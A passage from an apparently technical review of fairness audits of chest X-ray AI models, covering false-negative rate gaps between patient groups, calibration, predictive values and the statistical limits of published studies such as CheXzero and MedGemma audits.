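If Yes has a probability of 0.12 and No has 0.48, the score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 0.2. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025) found that such scores agreed closely with the models' full answers, even though those answers did not always begin with Yes or No.

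This method fails when a provider hides the token probabilities, or when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and use the share of Yes answers as the score. Twenty repetitions give a score in steps of 0.05. Random sampling must be switched on, because a model that always picks the most probable token will give practically the same answer every time.

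Neither kind of score is automatically calibrated. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by the model's confidence and averages the difference between confidence and the share of correct answers. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* reports errors from 0.25 to 0.51 for the language models with a usable score, which indicates very poor calibration.

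Even a low expected calibration error would not establish calibration in the theorems' sense. Suppose 100 patients have a P(Yes) of 0.9 and all of them are ill, while another 100 have a P(Yes) of 0.1 and 20 of them are ill. The model is 90% confident in all 200 answers and 180 are correct, so the error is zero. But 20% of the patients with a score of 0.1 are ill, twice the rate their score predicts. A study of underdiagnosis should therefore compare P(Yes) itself with the rate of illness.

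### Equality reached by missing everyone

*Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested three models that answer in text. It covers six findings and image collections from three institutions: MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and OpenI (mostly routine US outpatients). On PadChest, MedGemma never reported a finding as present in 21,862 judgments, and CheXagent's FNR was 100% for five of the six findings and 89% for the sixth, an enlarged heart. On MIMIC-CXR, however, CheXagent's FNR ranged from 8% to 44%.

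Some of the PadChest figures rest on very few patients, since the number with each finding ranged from 6 to 222. The collections also differ in how they were labeled and in how sick their patients were, so the audit cannot show how much of the change came from the model. CheXagent's token scores still ranked the PadChest patients with an AUROC of 0.69, so a lower threshold would have caught some of the disease. MedGemma was silent when the researchers asked about all six findings at once, but not when they asked about each one separately.

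A model that always answers "absent" has an underdiagnosis gap of zero. Its FNR is 100% and its FPR is 0% in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds. Its PPV is undefined because it makes no positive calls, and its false omission rate in each group equals the base rate. Its accuracy is also high when disease is rare. No finding in the PadChest sample had a base rate above 9.3%, so MedGemma was right more than 90% of the time on each finding by always answering "absent".

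The gap can be misleading even when a model does not fail completely. A model with FNRs of 98% and 100% has a gap of 2 points, while a model with FNRs of 10% and 20% has a gap of 10 points but is far better for both groups. Reports of a gap should therefore include the FNR of each group.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, November 2026) found the same kind of failure. It tested five models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about NIH images, balanced by sex, age, finding and correct answer. On the 432 images with pneumothorax, MedGemma detected 38% of cases and Lingshu 67%, but Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision detected none. The study found no disparity by sex or age, but Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision could not have shown a disparity in FNR for pneumothorax because they missed every case.

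### Disease information that does not reach the answer

Kale and Bajwa then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict pneumothorax from each model's hidden state just before the answer. Hidden states are lists of numbers that a model computes while processing an image and a question. They did this on NIH images and on a second set in which radiologists had outlined every pneumothorax. On the second set, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision again detected 0 of 432 cases, but the probe reached AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75, respectively. For the two models that did detect cases, it reached 0.85 and 0.89.

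A model that answers poorly may therefore still have information about the disease. However, the probe may have partly detected the chest tubes that doctors use to treat pneumothorax. It did much worse on the NIH images when the researchers left out patients with pneumothorax who had a visible tube. The radiologists' outlines make it less likely that the probe detected only tubes, but a tube can still appear beside a real pneumothorax. A hospital would also need to train a new classifier on labelled images to use this information.

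Adjusting the threshold would not have fixed Qwen2.5-VL either. Its average P(Yes) on NIH images with pneumothorax was 0.026, so a much lower threshold would have produced some positive calls. But the score's AUROC was only 0.59, so the model would have flagged nearly as many healthy patients as ill ones.

Changing the prompt can have much the same effect as moving a threshold. With the default question, HuatuoGPT-Vision detected 1 of 432 lung nodules. When Kale and Bajwa required a one-word answer, it detected 79%, but the false positive rate rose by about as much. The new wording made the model more likely to answer Yes but hardly improved its ability to tell whether a nodule was present.

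### Answers that do not depend on the image

An FNR can be low even if the model never sees an X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* includes a version of MedGemma that received only the question. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, it answered 91.8% correctly, an FNR of about 8%. Gemma-4-26B, which saw the images, scored 4.5 points lower. The text-only model did well because it answered Yes to 93% of all questions about whether a finding was present, so its FPR was very high.

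The same study tests whether models use the image by replacing a patient's X-ray with one from another patient who has the opposite label. A model that relies on the image should then change its answer. Four of the eight systems clearly used the image, but changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers. LLaVA-Med, which answered Yes regardless of the image, changed none.

Describing the patient in the prompt can also create a difference between groups that is not in the images. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three general-purpose models that there was an image and asked them to diagnose it, but attached none. He varied the patient's age, sex and race and repeated each request 100 times. When the prompt described a 32-year-old Black man with a chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77 times. For a white man of the same age, its most common diagnosis was pneumothorax,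 given 54 times. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed sarcoidosis in 43 requests for the young Black man and 13 for a young Black woman, and refused all remaining chest X-ray requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused.

Vohra notes that sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the US, so the experiment cannot separate a stereotype from knowledge of base rates. Either way, a diagnosis without an image is an error. The experiment does not show how strongly demographic words affect a model that has the image. *MedQA-MM* (2026) describes a case in which adding a patient's race or ethnicity changed GPT-5.4-mini's diagnosis even when the model had the images, but it chose the case as a striking example. Yang and colleagues added demographic words to CheXzero's sentences, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the differences between groups for lung opacity and "no finding" but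 not for pneumonia.

### What to fix and disclose

A report of underdiagnosis should give the exact prompt, including any words about the patient's age, sex or race. Researchers should choose the prompt before they see the test results, since otherwise they could try several wordings and publish the one with the smallest gap. Yu and colleagues compared their two prompts and found that MedGemma gave the same answer 90% of the time, mostly "absent", but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.20. LLaVA-Med reported no finding in 60,070 judgments with one prompt and every finding with the other, so its FNR went from 100% to 0%.

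If the model produces a score, the report should name the threshold rule, the validation data and the resulting threshold for each finding. It should also give results separately for each hospital, because a model's FNR at a hospital in Boston is weak evidence of its FNR at one in Alicante. Yu and colleagues compared FNRs between pairs of institutions for two models and six findings, and 24 of the 36 comparisons showed a significant difference.

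An evaluation should count refusals and unreadable answers as a separate category in each group, because excluding them can hide a gap between groups. Suppose each of two groups has 100 ill patients. In group A, the model answers Yes for 80 and No for 20. In group B, it answers Yes for 60 and No for 15, and refuses to answer for 25. If refusals are excluded, the FNR is 20% in both groups. If they count as misses, it is 20% in A and 40% in B. A difference in refusal rates is plausible, because the rates in Vohra's experiment varied with the description of the patient.

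Results also depend on the rule for reading the model's answers. When *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* used a shorter question, LLaVA-Med gave a readable answer in only 1.5% of cases, and every one was a "No" that the software had taken from a sentence such as "The chest No. is a reference number". Yu and colleagues' software had a fallback rule for replies that described the whole X-ray as normal. In one of Vohra's tests, about a skin mole, Claude named a disease in the diagnosis field 94 times, and in 62 of these its explanation acknowledged that the image was missing. Researchers who read only the explanation would count those 62 as refusals, while hospital software that reads only the diagnosis field would record a disease.

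Whether a refusal should count as a missed disease depends on what the hospital does next. If it sends the X-ray to a radiologist, the patient may lose only some time. If its software treats any response other than Yes as normal, the patient is in the same position as someone the model wrongly cleared.

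## Comparing false-negative rates between groups

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of ill patients whose disease the model misses. It counts only ill patients, so a group can't get a low rate just because most of its members are healthy. Accuracy, however, can be high for that reason. MedGemma was right more than 90% of the time on PadChest while missing every ill patient. This difference is the main reason to put the FNR at the top of a report on underdiagnosis.

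### Equal opportunity

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the formal requirement that the FNR match between groups, called equal opportunity. In its main example, lending, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In a chest X-ray service, people who are ill correspond to those who would repay, and a positive call corresponds to the loan because it leads to care.

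Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of every group. A perfect model always satisfies equal opportunity but can violate demographic parity. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, patients over 80 are labeled with disease about twice as often as those aged 18 to 40, so a model could flag equal shares of the two groups only by making mistakes.

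*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* found that, in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, a single cutoff for everyone made it much harder for Black people who would not default to qualify for a loan than for white people who would not default. The paper also argues that equal opportunity gives lenders a reason to improve their predictions. It makes them accept more risk in groups whose behaviour they predict poorly, so they bear the cost of poor prediction. In this sample, the lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalised odds.

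This second argument applies only partly to medicine. If a hospital lowers the threshold for a group whose images the model classifies poorly, the hospital's radiologists have more images to check. But healthy patients in that group also get more false alarms and follow-up scans, so the group still bears some of the burden of the model's poor performance.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defend equal false-negative rates even where base rates differ. They write that if a model misses more disease in Black patients because the disease is less common among them, that group is still at a disadvantage. This seems right, because a missed pneumonia does the same damage to a patient whether the disease is common or rare in people of the same race. But it does not follow that a hospital should make the model worse for one group to reach equality. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues themselves doubt that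 this would be ethical, and they do not expect a model to perform equally well at every age, because some groups' images are harder to read.

Hardt and colleagues also warn that a violation of their criterion is a reason to investigate, not proof of unfairness. They construct two situations with different causes in which the FNR and every similar statistic are identical, so an FNR gap does not identify its cause.

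### The 2021 study

The evidence that made underdiagnosis gaps a prominent concern predates today's vision-language models. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a conventional image-recognition network, on labelled X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH collection, and also on all three combined, with 707,626 images and eight shared labels. For each collection, they used a single threshold for all patients, chosen to maximise F1, and measured underdiagnosis as the false-positive rate for "no finding".

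In MIMIC-CXR, the network missed disease more often in women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The patients under 20 were probably 18 or 19, since Yang and colleagues count no MIMIC-CXR patients under 18. Rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data.

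Groups in which the network missed more disease also had fewer false alarms. If the network were less reliable for these groups, both error rates would probably be higher, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that it was selectively labeling their members healthy. But a single threshold for all groups would produce the same pattern if it were too high for one group's scores. Other researchers have also objected to the study's labels and to the mix of patients in its test sets.

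The NIH data were an exception, as the network missed disease there most often in men and in patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that small numbers may be part of the reason, since the test set had only 37 images from patients over 80 with the label "no finding". Underdiagnosis is measured on images with a recorded disease, and there were probably even fewer of those. Patients over 80 supplied 1% of the NIH images, which implies about 64 of the 6,373 in the test set, and subtracting the 37 leaves around 27. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with an illness that its researchers are studying, so its patients may differ from those of an ordinary hospital.

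Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report confidence intervals that are too narrow for comparing groups of patients. They trained each network five times from different random starting points, tested all five versions on the same patients, and calculated the intervals from the variation between runs. The intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the test set, and this uncertainty matters most for small groups.

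### The ranking reverses for negative calls

In the study's supplement, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also report a less noticed result, the false discovery rate of "no finding", which is the false omission rate for disease. By this measure, women tended to fare better than men and younger patients better than older ones, although the FNR had shown women and younger patients to be worse off.

They attribute the reversal to base rates. Table 4 illustrates this with 1,000 patients in each of two age groups. The numbers of ill patients match the MIMIC-CXR base rates, but the error rates are invented.

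Table 4. More missed disease but safer negative calls

| | Aged 18 to 40 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 370 | 770 |
| Ill, called healthy | 111 | 77 |
| Healthy, called healthy | 504 | 138 |
| FNR | 30% | 10% |
| FPR | 20% | 40% |
| False omission rate | 18% | 36% |

The model is three times as likely to miss an ill patient in the younger group as in the older group. But among patients the model calls healthy, younger ones are half as likely to be ill as older ones. The younger group has so many healthy people that those it calls healthy include more than four of them for each missed patient, compared with fewer than two in the older group.

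In general, with p for the base rate,

odds of illness after a negative call = p/(1 − p) × FNR/(1 − FPR).

The first factor is the odds of illness before the X-ray, which are 5.7 times as high in the older group. The second is how much a negative call lowers those odds. It multiplies them by 0.375 in the younger group and 0.167 in the older group, so it lowers them less in the younger group. The ratio of these two numbers is 2.25, which is too small to offset the difference in base rates. The younger group would do worse on both measures only if the ratio exceeded 5.7.

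In comparisons by race, a smaller gap in miss rates is enough to prevent a reversal, because the odds of recorded disease in MIMIC-CXR are only about 1.5 times as high for White patients as for Black patients. If the FPRs were equal and the model missed ill Black patients twice as often as ill White patients, Black patients would be worse off by both measures. If it missed them only 1.2 times as often, the two measures would rank the groups in opposite orders.

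A headline such as "the model underdiagnoses young patients" is therefore true when underdiagnosis is measured by the FNR, but can be false when it is measured by the false omission rate. The FNR is the better measure of which ill patients the model misses. But a clinician who reads only that headline could easily and wrongly trust a negative result more in an 85-year-old than in a 30-year-old.

### Yang and colleagues' audit of CheXzero

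Yang and colleagues studied this question in vision-language models by testing CheXzero on all five public datasets. CheXzero learned without disease labels, so in theory it had less opportunity to pick up biases from human labelling.

The pattern on MIMIC-CXR resembled that of 2021. CheXzero misclassified ill patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and the rate was substantially higher for Black women. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. The groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues report that the disparities also held on CheXpert, NIH and VinDr-CXR, and that a second vision-language model, KAD, gave similar results. However, the group sizes they give for MIMIC-CXR are those of the whole collection, which is also CheXzero's training data, so its error rates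 on new patients could be different.

Yang and colleagues also found that CheXzero's internal representation of an image contains considerable demographic information. A simple classifier trained on this representation recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while three radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information may drive the gaps. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found such information in six similar models but caution that its presence does not prove a model uses it to diagnose disease.

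#### The comparison with radiologists

The audit claims that CheXzero has larger gaps between groups than human experts do. This claim rests mainly on CheXpert's test set of 666 images, which three radiologists had also read. CheXzero's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.94 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest that contains the heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and lung opacity, so it performed at least as well as the radiologists. But its FNR differed more between groups than theirs did, with the largest difference between Black women and White men. Yang and colleagues also report larger gaps for CheXzero on VinDr-CXR, where they could compare patients only by sex and age.

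The design may favour the radiologists. Yang and colleagues averaged the three radiologists' results, which reduces chance errors, but had only one set of results for CheXzero. In a small group, one set of results can show a sizeable gap by chance. The radiologists also set their own level of caution, and a reader who misses few patients overall is unlikely to show a large gap between groups.

#### How 666 images produced a p-value of 10⁻¹³¹

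For enlarged cardiomediastinum, Yang and colleagues report p-values of about 10⁻¹³¹ by sex, 10⁻¹⁰³ by age, 10⁻⁹² by race and 10⁻²⁰⁶ for Black women against White men. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. Values this small make a real difference seem nearly certain, but a test set of this size, with few patients in some groups, cannot justify that certainty.

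The p-values come from a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two lists of numbers by checking how often a number from one exceeds a number from the other. But the 666 images give only one FNR gap for CheXzero and one average gap for the radiologists. The lists probably came from bootstrapping, which Yang and colleagues used for their confidence intervals. This method calculates the gap 1,000 times, each time on 666 images drawn at random from the test set, with repeats allowed.

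If the test compared 1,000 such gaps for CheXzero with 1,000 for the radiologists, one can work backwards from the p-value. Let A be the share of all pairs in which CheXzero's gap is the larger one and n the number of gaps in each list. The test statistic is then approximately

z = (A − 0.5) × n / √((2n + 1)/12).

A p-value of 10⁻¹³¹ corresponds to a z of about 24.4. With n = 1,000, this gives an A of 0.81, meaning that CheXzero's gap by sex was larger than the radiologists' in 81% of pairs. The same calculation gives 78% for age, 76% for race and 90% for Black women compared with White men.

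These percentages suggest that CheXzero's gaps were larger, but they are far from conclusive. The p-values are tiny because the test treats every resample as new evidence. With 10,000 resamples and the same 81%, the p-value would fall below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰ even if no patients were added.

#### How many ill patients each group holds

Yang and colleagues do not give the number of ill patients in each group of the test set, but other figures allow an estimate. In their count of the full CheXpert collection, 5.4% of images come from Black patients, which implies about 36 of the 666 in the test set. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022) reports that among CheXpert scans from Black patients, 49% are of women and 33% show a pleural effusion. Table 5 applies these shares, and those for other groups, to the test set.

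Table 5. Estimated numbers in the CheXpert test set

| Group | Images | With pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 395 | 158 |
| Women | 271 | 111 |
| White men | 225 | 92 |
| Black patients | 36 | 12 |
| Black women | 18 | 6 |

The true numbers will differ somewhat because the test set is a random sample and radiologists relabelled it, but the FNR for Black women with a pleural effusion is probably calculated from about six images. If the model missed one of them, the FNR would be 17% (95% confidence interval 3% to 56%). For all Black patients, two misses out of 12 would also give 17% (5% to 45%).

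The images in the CheXpert test set are not all independent, because some patients have more than one. Stanford AIMI, which distributes the data, counts 668 test X-rays from 500 patients. If the model misses an effusion on one image of a patient, it may well miss it on the next. According to *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025), 4.8% of CheXpert patients are Black, so there may be only about 24 Black patients in the test set.

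Researchers can avoid such small groups when they assemble a test set. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) sampled 35 positive images for each of 11 diseases in each of four racial and ethnic groups from MIMIC-CXR. This is a clear improvement, but 7 misses out of 35 still give an interval from 10% to 36%. A study needs about 290 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between FNRs of 20% and 30%.

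#### Gaps across 48 findings in PadChest

Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero on the 39,053 PadChest images that physicians had labelled. They selected 48 findings with more than 100 cases each and an AUROC of at least 0.7. The FNR differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48. The largest difference was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules.

Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. Suppose a finding has 102 cases, split equally between the sexes, and the model's true FNR is 25% for each sex. The measured FNRs would differ by more than 5 percentage points over half the time. With 1,000 cases, that would happen about 7% of the time. The count of 31 therefore means little without the number of cases for each finding.

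The published confidence intervals do not solve this problem. For multiple nodules, with 102 cases, the interval for the gap between sexes is 22.5 to 26.0 points. If there were about 51 patients of each sex, the interval should extend at least 12 points either way under the most favourable assumptions. The gap for this finding may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

The differences by age are harder to dismiss. Between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, the gap exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings. Chance would rarely produce so many gaps this large, even with fairly small groups. The largest gap, 100 points, was for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes in the neck). CheXzero found every case in one age group and none in the other, but missing a tube, though an error, is not underdiagnosis.

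#### The comparison with a supervised model

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero, a vision-language model, with a DenseNet trained on disease labels. The two had almost the same AUROC for "no finding" on the MIMIC-CXR test set (0.85 and 0.84). CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on that test set for every attribute and task, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the other four datasets. Which model looks fairer therefore depends on the hospital, so these results do not show that vision-language models are less fair than older ones. A hospital choosing between the two would have to test both on its own patients.

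### Later foundation models

Later studies have used much larger samples. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues) analysed 243,331 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. It compared classifiers trained on the image representations of several foundation models with an ordinary supervised network. With the supervised network, the FPR for "no finding" was 7.1 percentage points higher for Black than for White patients (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 8.8). The gap was 8.5 points with the image model RadDino and 6.6 points with Google's CXR Foundation. The gaps between women and men were smaller, at 1.5 to 2 points. The racial gaps shrank by about a fifth when a language model, rather than the usual rule-based program, extracted the labels from the reports, so part of the original gap may come from the labels.

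These figures are better evidence of a racial gap than the CheXpert comparison because the test set is about 55 times as large, with about 36,500 images, and the interval excludes zero by a wide margin. The gap they show is moderate. However, the figures come from the same Boston hospital as much of the earlier evidence.

*Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, examined about 1.3 million X-rays with RadDino, CheXagent and a Google model. The researchers first classified each image by whether it was closer to typical normal or typical abnormal images, much as CheXzero compares an image with two sentences. They then trained a classifier on the same representations. For CheXagent, this raised the AUROC on frontal images from 0.87 to 0.97, but differences between groups remained. The largest were between age groups, up to 28 percentage points in the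 rate of missed disease and 30 in the rate of false alarms. Both figures are gaps between the best and worst groups, which tend to be larger than gaps between two groups chosen in advance.

CheXagent did not answer questions in words in this study, so these results are only weak evidence about its gaps when it does. There is less evidence on models that write. *FairLLaVA* (2026) measured differences between groups in the quality of generated reports and found small gaps for MedGemma and several other models, but these models also wrote substantially worse reports than the best models did. As with FNRs, a gap can be small because a model serves every group poorly. *BiasICL* (2025) tested three commercial models on pneumothorax with example images in the prompt, and found that the share of ill patients among each group's examples affected the disparities. The examples a hospital puts in its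 prompt could therefore create or widen a gap.

In contrast, Kale and Bajwa found no disparity by sex or age in their balanced test. Other recent audits, including *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) and work by Sourget and colleagues, use AUROC to compare how well models rank patients, so they do not measure how many ill patients a model misses at a given threshold.

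The studies provide the strongest evidence for a gap by age. The evidence for a racial gap is good in MIMIC-CXR but weak elsewhere, because the only other test is in CheXpert, which has few Black patients with radiologists' labels. Gaps by sex are mostly small and vary between datasets.

### False alarms, negative calls and the threshold

The FNR contains no information about healthy patients. In Table 3, the threshold with the fewest missed patients also produced the most false alarms. A hospital that lowers the threshold for one group to close an underdiagnosis gap can therefore cause that group to have more unnecessary follow-up scans than other groups.

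Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues make this point about group-specific thresholds and add practical objections. The hospital has to know each patient's group, and self-reported race is not always consistent. Combining four racial groups, two sexes and five age bands already requires 40 thresholds, and many of the combined groups would have too few patients to set one reliably.

A clinician cannot judge from the FNR alone how likely a patient with a negative call is to be ill, because that also depends on the base rate. In Table 4, the group with the lower FNR had the larger share of ill patients among its negative calls.

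The FNR for "no finding" also combines diseases that differ in how visible and urgent they are. In the 2021 study, the patients the network missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. A group with more lung lesions could therefore have a higher overall FNR even if the network missed each disease equally often in every group. Reporting each disease's FNR separately avoids this problem but leaves fewer patients in each comparison.

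Finally, the FNR gap between two groups depends on the threshold, and changing the threshold can reverse it. Suppose that among patients with disease in group A, 10% score below 0.2 and 30% score from 0.2 up to 0.5. In group B, 20% score below 0.2 and 10% score from 0.2 up to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.2, the model misses 10% of patients with disease in A and 20% in B. At 0.5, it misses 40% in A and 30% in B. A report that gives only one threshold could therefore show either group as underdiagnosed, depending on the threshold chosen.

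Sourget and colleagues found that CheXzero's scores all lay close to 0.5, so moving the threshold by a few hundredths could change many patients' classifications. A hospital that adopts a different threshold from the one used in a published audit should remeasure each group's false-negative rate.

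## Comparing calibration and predictive values between groups

The case for calibration within groups is that a clinician can act on a score of 0.30 in the same way for every patient. If the scores are too low in one group, the clinician will treat its members as healthier than they are.

### How an understated risk leads to missed disease

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients with the same risks. In each group, 600 patients have a 2% chance of pneumonia, 300 have a 20% chance and 100 have a 60% chance, so 132 are ill. The model's scores match these risks in A but are half as high in B. The hospital follows up every patient with a score of at least 0.15.

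Table 6. Identical risks but different scores

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for true risks of 2%, 20% and 60% | 0.02, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.01, 0.10, 0.30 |
| Patients followed up | 400 | 100 |
| Ill, not followed up | 12 | 72 |
| FNR | 9% | 55% |
| PPV | 30% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 2% | 8% |

The AUROC is the same in both groups, but the model misses six times as many ill patients in B, because the 300 patients with a 20% risk have a score of only 0.10. In effect, the hospital follows up patients in A at a true risk of 15% and patients in B at a true risk of 30%. B's PPV is higher only because patients in B need a higher true risk to get follow-up.

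*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) describes the same effect with COMPAS. If a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, detaining everyone with an 8 would be equivalent to openly setting a lower risk threshold for Black defendants.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, distinguish calibration within groups from between-group calibration, a weaker condition that requires only that a score correspond to the same risk in every group. If a score of 0.30 meant a 60% risk in every group, the model would meet the weaker condition, but the hospital would undertreat every group.

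### Measuring calibration in each group

Researchers usually start with a calibration curve. They sort a group's patients into bins by score and plot the share of ill patients in each bin against the bin's average score. Points above the diagonal mean that the scores understate the risk. Each group needs its own curve, with a confidence interval at every point. If 10 of the 50 patients in a bin are ill, the observed risk is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from 11% to 33%.

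The calibration intercept and slope summarise the curve in two numbers. Researchers fit this equation separately in each group:

log-odds of illness = intercept + slope × log-odds of the score

Researchers can check calibration by fitting a logistic regression of illness on the log-odds of the scores. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too spread out. To find out whether the scores are too low overall, researchers often fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept. In group B of Table 6, this intercept is about 0.92, so the patients' odds of illness are about 2.5 times what their scores imply.

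Papers on AI more often report the expected calibration error (ECE), which for a disease score is the average distance between score and observed risk across patients. It is 0 in A and 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.066 in B. ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether scores understate or overstate risk. If B's scores were 0.03, 0.30 and 0.90, its ECE would still be 0.066, but the model would miss no more patients in B than in A.

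ECE is also biased upward, especially in small groups. Even when scores are perfectly calibrated, the share of ill patients in a bin differs from the average score by chance, and ECE counts every such difference as an error. For perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and sorted into ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.01 in a group of 10,000 patients and about 0.10 in a group of 100. A minority group can therefore look badly calibrated just because it is small. Researchers can check for this by drawing many samples of the smaller group's size from the larger group and calculating the ECE of each.

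If a hospital uses only the model's calls, calibration matters mainly near the threshold. In Table 6, a score of 0.50 instead of 0.60 would change no decision, but a score of 0.10 instead of 0.20 means that 60 ill patients get no follow-up. With a threshold of 0.15, the hospital should check whether about 15% of the patients in each group who score close to 0.15 are ill. It needs roughly 200 such patients per group to estimate this share to within 5 percentage points. Calibration error averaged over all patients can hide an error at the threshold, especially when the finding is rare and most scores are close to zero.

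### Predictive values at a threshold

Even with perfect calibration, the PPV at a threshold can differ between groups because the flagged patients in one group may have higher scores, as in the variation on Table 2. In that case, the hospital still applies the same standard to both groups. In Table 6, the PPVs differ because the hospital in effect applies different standards. We cannot tell from the PPVs alone which explanation is right, and the same is true of the false omission rates.

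Loi and Heitz note that for a model that answers only Yes or No, between-group calibration is the same as equal predictive values, so a report should give each group's PPV and false omission rate with confidence intervals. For the invented 1,000 patients with a base rate of 10%, the PPV is 47% (95% interval 40% to 55%) and the false omission rate is 2.4% (1.6% to 3.7%). For a group of 100 patients with the same proportions, the intervals widen to 26% to 69% for the PPV and 0.7% to 8.4% for the false omission rate. The smaller group's false omission rate could therefore be lower than the larger group's or more than three times as high.

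Predictive values also change with the base rate, which can vary even within one dataset. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report that pneumothorax appears in 3.1% of the NIH training images they used and 10.4% of the test images. For a model with an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10%, that difference would raise the PPV from 20% to 48%.

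### Calibration gaps in chest X-ray models

The largest study of this question used conventional networks rather than vision-language models. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR and compared both error rates and ECE between groups. The networks differed in task, settings and training method. Some training methods gave more weight to underrepresented groups, while others removed demographic information from the network's representation of the image.

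With ordinary training, the rate of missed disease differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Several of the other methods reduced these gaps with little loss of AUROC. For an enlarged heart, they closed a 20-point gap in false negative rate between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in expected calibration error (ECE). The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race, and −0.45 for sex and race combined. The networks with smaller error-rate gaps also had lower F1 scores.

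The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues links this result to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. However, the theorem does not make the result unavoidable, because the study's gap covers only one error rate at a threshold, and a calibrated score can equalise one such rate between groups. The training methods are a likelier cause. Removing information about age tends to make the scores of younger and older patients more alike. Since the "no finding" label is far more common among the youngest adults than among patients over 80, the same average score cannot match the label's frequency in both groups. The correlations do not show how much calibration a network loses when its error-rate gap shrinks.

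A small gap in one dataset also did not guarantee a small gap in another. One network trained on CheXpert missed disease at almost the same rate in women and men on that dataset, but on MIMIC-CXR its miss rate was 3.2 percentage points higher in women.

Few studies have measured calibration by patient group in medical vision-language models. In the most direct measurement, *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, Shen, Szeto and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about pleural effusion in 1,062 MIMIC-CXR patients, with four other patients as examples in the prompt. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 28%. It differed by 4.9 percentage points between women and men and by 23.3 points between patients under 60 and older ones. With about 500 patients in each group, chance could produce a difference of 5 or 6 points, so only the age gap is convincing. This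 ECE measures the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, so it does not show whether the model understated the risk of disease in either age group.

Shen and colleagues also tested a correction. They asked the model the same question without an X-ray, first about any patient and then about a patient of a particular sex or age. They used these answers to adjust its later answers, assuming that without an image it should be equally confident in Yes and No. This reduced the age gap to 1.6 points and the sex gap to 3.7, but the overall ECE was still 17%. The assumption is questionable, because the best estimate without an image is the group's base rate, which is seldom 50%. The examples in the prompt may add to the calibration error, because *BiasICL* found that models pick up each group's base rate from such examples, and four patients cannot represent the base rates of several groups.

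Pedersen and colleagues plotted calibration curves for classifiers that they trained on the image representations of MedCLIP, a vision-language model. All the classifiers were miscalibrated to some degree. For pneumothorax in PadChest, the curves for women and men looked alike, but the test set had only 26 positive images from women and 56 from men. The worst curve was for images from one manufacturer's scanners, and only four of those images showed a pneumothorax.

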